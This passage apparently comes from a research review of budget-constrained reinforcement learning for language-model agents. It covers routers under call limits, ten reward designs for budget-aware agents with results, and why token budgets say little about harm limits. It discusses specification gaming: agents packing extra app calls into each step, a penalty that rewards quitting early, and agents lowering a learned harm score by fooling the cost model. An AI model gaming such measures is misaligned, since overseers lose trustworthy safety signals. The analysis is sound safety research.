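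To enforce a strict limit, the program gives the router the remaining budget and blocks the expensive model once the budget can't cover another call. The table shows success rates with at most 5 or 15 calls to the expensive model, for two routers trained with different values of λ and for a simple rule that uses the expensive model until its calls run out.

| Tasks | Calls allowed | Expensive model first | Router, small λ | Router, large λ |
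|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 5 | 49.5% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Household | 15 | 54.5% | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| Science | 5 | 44.7% | 45.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | 15 | 52.5% | 59.5% | 54.5% |
| Apps | 5 | 59.5% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| Apps | 15 | 65.5% | 66.5% | 65.0% |

The router with a large λ did best when limited to 5 calls. When 15 were allowed, it used only 45% to 60% of them, and the router with a small λ did best. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a router with a fixed λ doesn't fully adapt to different limits, even when its prompt states the remaining budget, and recommend training routers on the budget itself.

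The block enforces the limit on calls in every run, but it doesn't limit spending as strictly. Calls to the cheap model also cost money, and the tests did not count them against the limit.

### Agents trained for any budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, published in October 2026, train the agent that does the task to manage its own budget. They take the pairing of state and budget from Carrara and colleagues' 2019 paper, but their budget follows a different rule:

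b_t+1 = b_t − κ(a_t)

Here κ(a_t) is the amount the agent's latest turn used. The update is the same as Sauté RL's, but without discounting. The initial prompt includes the total budget, and after every turn the program writes the remaining budget into the agent's next prompt. An operator can therefore set a new budget by changing a number in the prompt.

The agents were versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, they wrote Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps, with a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps' interfaces. In BabyAI, a grid world described in text, they had a budget of turns. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each model size, environment and resource, using six budgets for each policy. In AppWorld, these budgets ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of the amount used by an agent trained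 only to succeed.

They compared ten ways of including the budget in the reward. In the table, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is spending divided by the budget, and e = max(0, c − 1) is the relative overspend. The fourth column gives the return for a success that spends 150% of the budget. The last column gives how many percentage points each design's success rate within budget fell below the best design's, averaged over all budgets and eight experiments.

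| When the penalty applies | Design | Return | Success at 150% | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | Trunc | R, with a forced stop at the budget | – | 7.56 |
| At the limit | Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| At the limit | Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Before the limit | Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Before the limit | Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.27 | 4.31 |
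| Gradually after the limit | Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(1, e) | 0.75 | 14.01 |
| Gradually after the limit | Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2e) | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Gradually after the limit | Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2e), with e^ the exponential | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| At a learned price | Rate | R − Λ if c > 1, otherwise R | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| At a learned price | Dual | Linear-Mag, minus Λ if c > 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |

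The learned penalty weight Λ rises when the agent exceeds a budget more often than a permitted rate, and falls otherwise. Each training budget has its own weight. If one 10% limit covered all budgets together, an agent could exceed a tight budget in 20% of attempts and still meet the limit by never exceeding a generous one.

Rate did worse than Dual, partly because it sometimes gave the agent nothing to learn from. The training algorithm runs eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail and overspend, Rate gives them equal scores, so none is reinforced. Dual also penalises the size of the overspend, so it can still favour the attempts that came closest to the budget.

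Linear-Mag probably did worst because its penalty is too weak. A success that uses twice the budget still earns 0.5, more than a failure within budget, so an agent can earn more by exceeding the budget when that helps it finish.

### What keeping to the budget cost

Lamb and colleagues measured success within budget separately from compliance, the share of attempts that end within budget without a forced stop, whether or not they succeed. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but its average gap in success was 6.00 points, compared with 3.33 for Gate and 2.92 for Dual, so its stricter penalty reduced success by about three points. Gate-Neg scores a failure within budget higher than a success that exceeds the budget. An agent that is unlikely to finish within budget therefore does best to stop early, which improves compliance without completing the task.

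No design was best at everything. Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest success rate at a single budget, in 20.1% of cases. Gate, which withholds the reward for any attempt that overspends, was most often within two points of the best, in 39.8% of cases. Gate's result weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that training directly on a strict limit is inherently unstable. Trunc, which stops training attempts at the limit, did worse than Gate, apparently because agents learn from seeing what happens after an attempt exceeds it.

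Although the untrained models had the same budget information in their prompts, they completed only 37% (9B) and 19% (4B) of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, which was larger than any training budget. Agents trained only to succeed did better but still often overspent. The stronger budget-based rewards improved both success within budget and compliance. In AppWorld, these gains extended to budgets not used in training. With step budgets, they also extended to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a separate test of personal assistants.

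The exact ranking of the designs is less certain because most comparisons used a single training run, all the agents came from one model family, and the environments were simulated. No design complied perfectly at every budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a forced stop. Compliance is imperfect partly because Λ is capped. The caps ensure that a success that overspends never scores below a failure that stays within budget, but once Λ reaches its cap, the agent can keep overspending more often than the permitted rate.

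### Why keeping to a token budget is weak evidence about harm

A token budget and a harm budget can use the same equations, but a token count is exact and a harm score is an estimate. An agent can lower its token count only by using fewer tokens, whereas it can lower a learned harm score either by causing less harm or by writing something the cost model misjudges. Staying within a token budget therefore shows that an agent can plan its token use, but doesn't test whether it would exploit errors in a learned cost.

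Even an exact count may leave out what the designer cares about. Lamb and colleagues' agents saved steps by doing more in each one. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained only to succeed. This was legitimate, since the prompt recommended it and the budget covered only steps. But when a budget is meant to limit harm, an agent defeats its purpose if it stays within the budget by causing harm that the cost model doesn't count.

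Harm also differs from token use in that it does not simply add up across answers. Two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and a program that scores each answer and subtracts the result from a budget would miss this. Dai and colleagues trained and tested Safe RLHF only on single exchanges and left longer conversations for later work.

A token budget is also easier to enforce than a limit on harm. A program can stop an agent at its last permitted token without analysing the text, but to block a harmful response before the user sees it, the program must first detect the harm, which depends on the same learned judgement that may be wrong.

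When costs can be counted exactly, an agent's failures to stay within budget are better evidence of how it would handle a limit on harm than its successes are. Lamb and colleagues' agents sometimes exceeded their budgets even though they were shown exactly how much remained after every turn. An agent with only an uncertain estimate of harm is unlikely to stay within its limit more reliably.

Evidence about harm is stronger when the judges had no part in the training signal. The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF is useful evidence because people labelled the responses, though they used the same definition of harm that had shaped the cost model. InferenceGuard's 100% comes from a learned cost model alone. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantees hold against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.
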